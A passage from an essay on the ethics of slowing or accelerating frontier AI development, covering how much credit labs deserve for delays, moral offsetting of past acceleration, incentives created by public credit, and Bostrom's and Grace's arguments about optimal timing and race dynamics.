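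How much good a delay did is a separate question from how much praise the agent deserves for it. The good done is the number of months of delay multiplied by the value of each month. The praise deserved also depends on the agent's reasons, the sacrifice involved and what the agent could have known.

| What happened | Delay | Praise for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A lab withholds a model for safety, and a rival unexpectedly releases an equal one the next day | 1 day | Possibly a lot |
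| A lab withholds a model to save chips, and no rival matches it for two months | 2 months | Little |
| A lab's training run fails, and the next model is three months late | Up to 3 months | None |

Ordinary people can approve of an act and disapprove of the person who did it, according to research described in *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026). In one experiment, participants thought it right to kill one person to save others but still thought badly of someone who *wanted* to do the killing. The review also finds that blame depends more strictly on evidence about mental states, while praise depends more on actions and outcomes. A company that announces a delay may therefore face fewer questions about its motives than one accused of racing, unless it admits its indifference, as Knobe's chairman did.

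### Offsetting past acceleration

A developer that sped up AI in the past might try to make up for it by slowing down later. Philosophers have discussed similar attempts as moral offsetting. Foerster (2019), in *Moral offsetting*, gives the example of someone who eats meat and donates to an animal welfare charity.

Vacchablogga's *Carbon offsetting ≠ moral offsetting* (2019) distinguishes moral offsetting from carbon offsetting, in which a person pays to reduce carbon dioxide emissions by at least as much as they emitted. A lab that brings AI forward by two months and later delays it by two is doing something like carbon offsetting, because the acceleration and the delay are both measured in months. A lab that speeds up AI and pays for safety research is doing something closer to moral offsetting, because somebody has to judge whether the research does as much good as the acceleration did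 harm.

Even an equal delay does not always fully offset an earlier acceleration. If a lab moved the whole frontier forward by two months in 2023 and moves it back by two months in early 2026, a capability originally due in 2027 will arrive on time. If the lab is worried about a catastrophe that only a 2027 model could cause, the delay fully offsets the acceleration. But the models due between the acceleration and the delay arrived two months early, and the delay does not help anyone they harmed.

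In *Carbon Offsetting* (2022), Baras rejects the idea that emitting and offsetting is morally equivalent to not emitting. He disputes both premises behind it, that the net result is the same and that only the net result matters. In the published version (2024), he concludes that people should offset their emissions but that avoiding them is better. John, Askell and Wilkinson, in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting* (2024), also doubt that offsetting makes things right.

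Some critics object that offsets shift harm from one group of people to another. Elson's *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms* defends carbon offsets against this objection. The objection seems stronger for AI, because a safer model in 2027 can't compensate a person who lost her savings to an AI-assisted fraud in 2024. According to an account presented in the University of Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar* (2022), past or future good works can make some harmful acts permissible, but perhaps not the breach of a duty owed to a particular person. On that view, a developer might offset a small increase in everyone's risk, but not what it owes to an identifiable victim.

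How the developer causes the later delay may also matter. Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity distinguish "sequestering", which removes one's own emissions from the air, from "forestalling", which prevents someone else's. They argue that sequestering often makes it permissible to impose a risk and that forestalling typically doesn't. *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks* questions this and proposes different conditions. If Barry and Cullity are right, a lab that raced ahead can better claim to have made up for it by slowing its own work than by lobbying for chip controls on its Chinese rivals.

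Racing can also reduce a lab's ability to undo the acceleration it caused. A lab with a six-month lead can bring AI forward by as much as six months. If its success then attracts money and competitors, its lead may shrink to one month, and by the rival bound it can then delay the frontier by only one month on its own. It would need its competitors' help to offset the other five months.

Accelerating AI with a plan to offset the harm later seems worse than accelerating by mistake and regretting it. Chan and Crummett (2019), in *Moral Indulgences*, use the term "moral indulgence" for doing something that would otherwise be wrong and offsetting it with a greater good that goes beyond duty. A developer that races now because it intends to be careful later is attempting a moral indulgence, but it may change its mind, lose its lead or go bankrupt before it offsets anything. Later delay doesn't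 make the earlier decision right, but it can reduce the damage from past acceleration, and developers should be encouraged to try it.

### Should people be generous with credit?

Generous credit could encourage restraint. Suppose that holding back a model for a month costs a lab $100 million, and that the goodwill it earns from customers, staff and regulators is worth $60 million. The lab would release the model, but if the goodwill were worth $120 million, it would hold the model back. Blame alone would encourage less restraint, because a lab that is ignored when it stops racing has less reason to stop.

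A lab can announce a delay at almost no expense, whether or not the delay is real. A lab that always meant to release a model in May can say it had planned for March and is waiting two months for safety. It would collect the $120 million without delaying anything. The rise in Anthropic's shares after it postponed a training run suggests that investors don't always punish such announcements.

Credit for withholding models can also favor companies that accelerated AI, because a company has to build a dangerous model before it can withhold one. Suppose lab A brings the frontier forward by four months, then withholds a model and delays the next capability by two months. Lab B never builds frontier models. If people count only the delays, A gets two months of credit and B gets none, although A has accelerated AI by two months overall, so any credit has to take the company's full record into account.

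People could solve much of this by giving generous credit only for delays that outsiders can check. Embedded evaluators can see when a model was ready and whether a training run stopped. Companies would get little credit for promising a delay and more for completing one. Karpf would probably still prefer legislation to public credit. He argues that regulation shapes what the market rewards, and a law also binds companies that don't care about their reputation.

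### Whether delay is good

All of this assumes that slower AI is better. If it is worse, credit and blame can still mirror each other, but those who speed AI up deserve the credit and those who delay it the blame.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a detailed case against long delays. He counts only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 with it. If launching it immediately carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, then a launch increases life expectancy when:

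(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. Launching raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. That threshold depends heavily on how long people would live if the launch succeeded. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 they would otherwise have left, the threshold would fall to 33% (1 − 40/60).

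But that calculation compares launching now with never launching, whereas an actual proposal to slow down would postpone the launch. In Bostrom's timing models, the risk falls as safety research advances. The best choice in these models is usually to wait less than ten years, and often not to wait at all when the initial risk is low. Waiting is worth least when safety research is very fast, because a short wait is enough, or very slow, because even a long wait achieves little.

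His framework also gives a rough test for a single month. A month's wait costs the people who die during it their chance of a much longer life, and gives everyone else a slightly safer launch. Ignoring smaller effects, it benefits people alive today if:

fall in risk > share of people who die that month × (1 − *x*)

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.06% of the world's people die each month. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, a month's delay is worthwhile if it cuts that risk by more than about 0.055 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but Bostrom's models require a larger one because they give everyone a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, about three times the real rate. He chose a constant rate for simplicity, but most deaths come late in life, so his models probably exaggerate the harm of short delays.

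Nobody knows how much a month of delay reduces the risk. The delay easily passes this test if Amodei is right about the value of an extra year or two, but it fails if developers use the time for advertising.

Bostrom also thinks some months of delay are worth more than others. He expects safety researchers to learn fastest just after developers have built a superintelligent system and can study it directly, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing briefly before full deployment. On his view, a month spent testing a finished system could deserve much more credit than a month's delay in early research, which might even deserve blame.

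Bostrom's conclusion depends on leaving out future generations. He notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could be best if they reduced existential risk and one counted everyone who might ever live. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, a much longer wait than most of Bostrom's 2026 models recommend. Bostrom also expects older people to prefer an earlier launch, because they have less time to wait. But the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in *full speed ahead* and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

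Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, made an early case for slowing it down in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She argues that people who fear that someone will build a machine that destroys humanity should at least consider trying to stop anyone from building such machines while it remains unclear how dangerous they are. People with this fear often respond by trying to build a safer machine first.

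The usual objection is that only cautious developers will slow down, so the others will get there first. Suppose a careful lab would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one, two months behind, would have a 15% chance. If the careful lab pauses for six months, the dangerous capability arrives two months later and the risk triples. Credit based only on the length of the delay would give the lab two months of credit for making a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom lists a shift towards less scrupulous developers among the ways a pause could backfire. He also fears that pausing too early will make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more.

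Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, replies that the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself, whereas in a normal arms race one side can pull ahead and win. If the careful lab's chance of causing a catastrophe is 14% instead of 5%, keeping it in front hardly helps, and two months of safety research could easily help more. The objection is also weaker when the careful lab's pause persuades others to slow down or leaves them with less to copy.

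The value of a delay by the leading developer alone depends on how much safer that developer is than the next one. Every lab has an incentive to believe it is much safer than its rivals, because that belief also justifies racing. A lab that says its pause would let reckless rivals take the lead is also claiming that it makes the world safer by staying ahead. Outsiders should ask for the same evidence for both claims, including test results that compare the lab's models with its rivals'.
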